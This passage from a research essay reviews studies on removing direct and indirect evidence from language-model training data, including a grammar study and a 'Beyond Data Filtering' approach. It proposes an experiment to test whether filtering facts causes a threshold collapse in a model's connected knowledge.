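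*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing indirect evidence from training text, though for grammar and not hazardous facts. Earlier work had shown that small language models can learn a grammatical rule even when researchers delete every sentence that directly illustrates it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues estimated which other sentences most helped the model learn it, removed the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random.

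On the five phenomena where a comparison was possible, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions also did less damage than removing indirect ones. A word-list filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used could therefore miss much of the text that teaches a model indirectly. Their filter may have worked as well as it did because it was so broad.

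Grammatical patterns run through a whole language, so a model probably sees far more indirect evidence for them than for a specific laboratory fact. Dai and colleagues also removed either direct or indirect evidence, never both, so their results don't show how much a model would still learn without either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that research hasn't yet established which training content leads to which dangerous capability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to steer unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the model during training and then delete that part. This could tolerate imperfect labels better than filtering does, but it still requires some way to recognise what is hazardous.

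### An experiment nobody has run

These results are evidence that models can reach the same knowledge by several routes, or rebuild it from related knowledge. None of them shows a network threshold, and most of the experiments couldn't have, because they removed single facts, for which the theory predicts a smooth decline, or compared only one or two amounts of filtering.

A suitable experiment would train many copies of a model on text about a harmless field, removing a different share of the field's facts at random for each copy, from none to nearly all. It would have to remove every mention of each chosen fact. It would then test directly whether each model knows the remaining facts, and whether it can connect distant ones by any route, with chain of thought allowed.

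If the field started at mean degree 5, deleting 60% of the facts would reduce direct recall to 40% but leave 63% of pairs connected. Deleting another 20% of the original facts would halve direct recall and disconnect almost all pairs. Steady forgetting would not produce this collapse. The difference would be hard to test in practice because models small enough to train dozens of times are poor at following long chains, so a threshold in their knowledge might never show in their answers.
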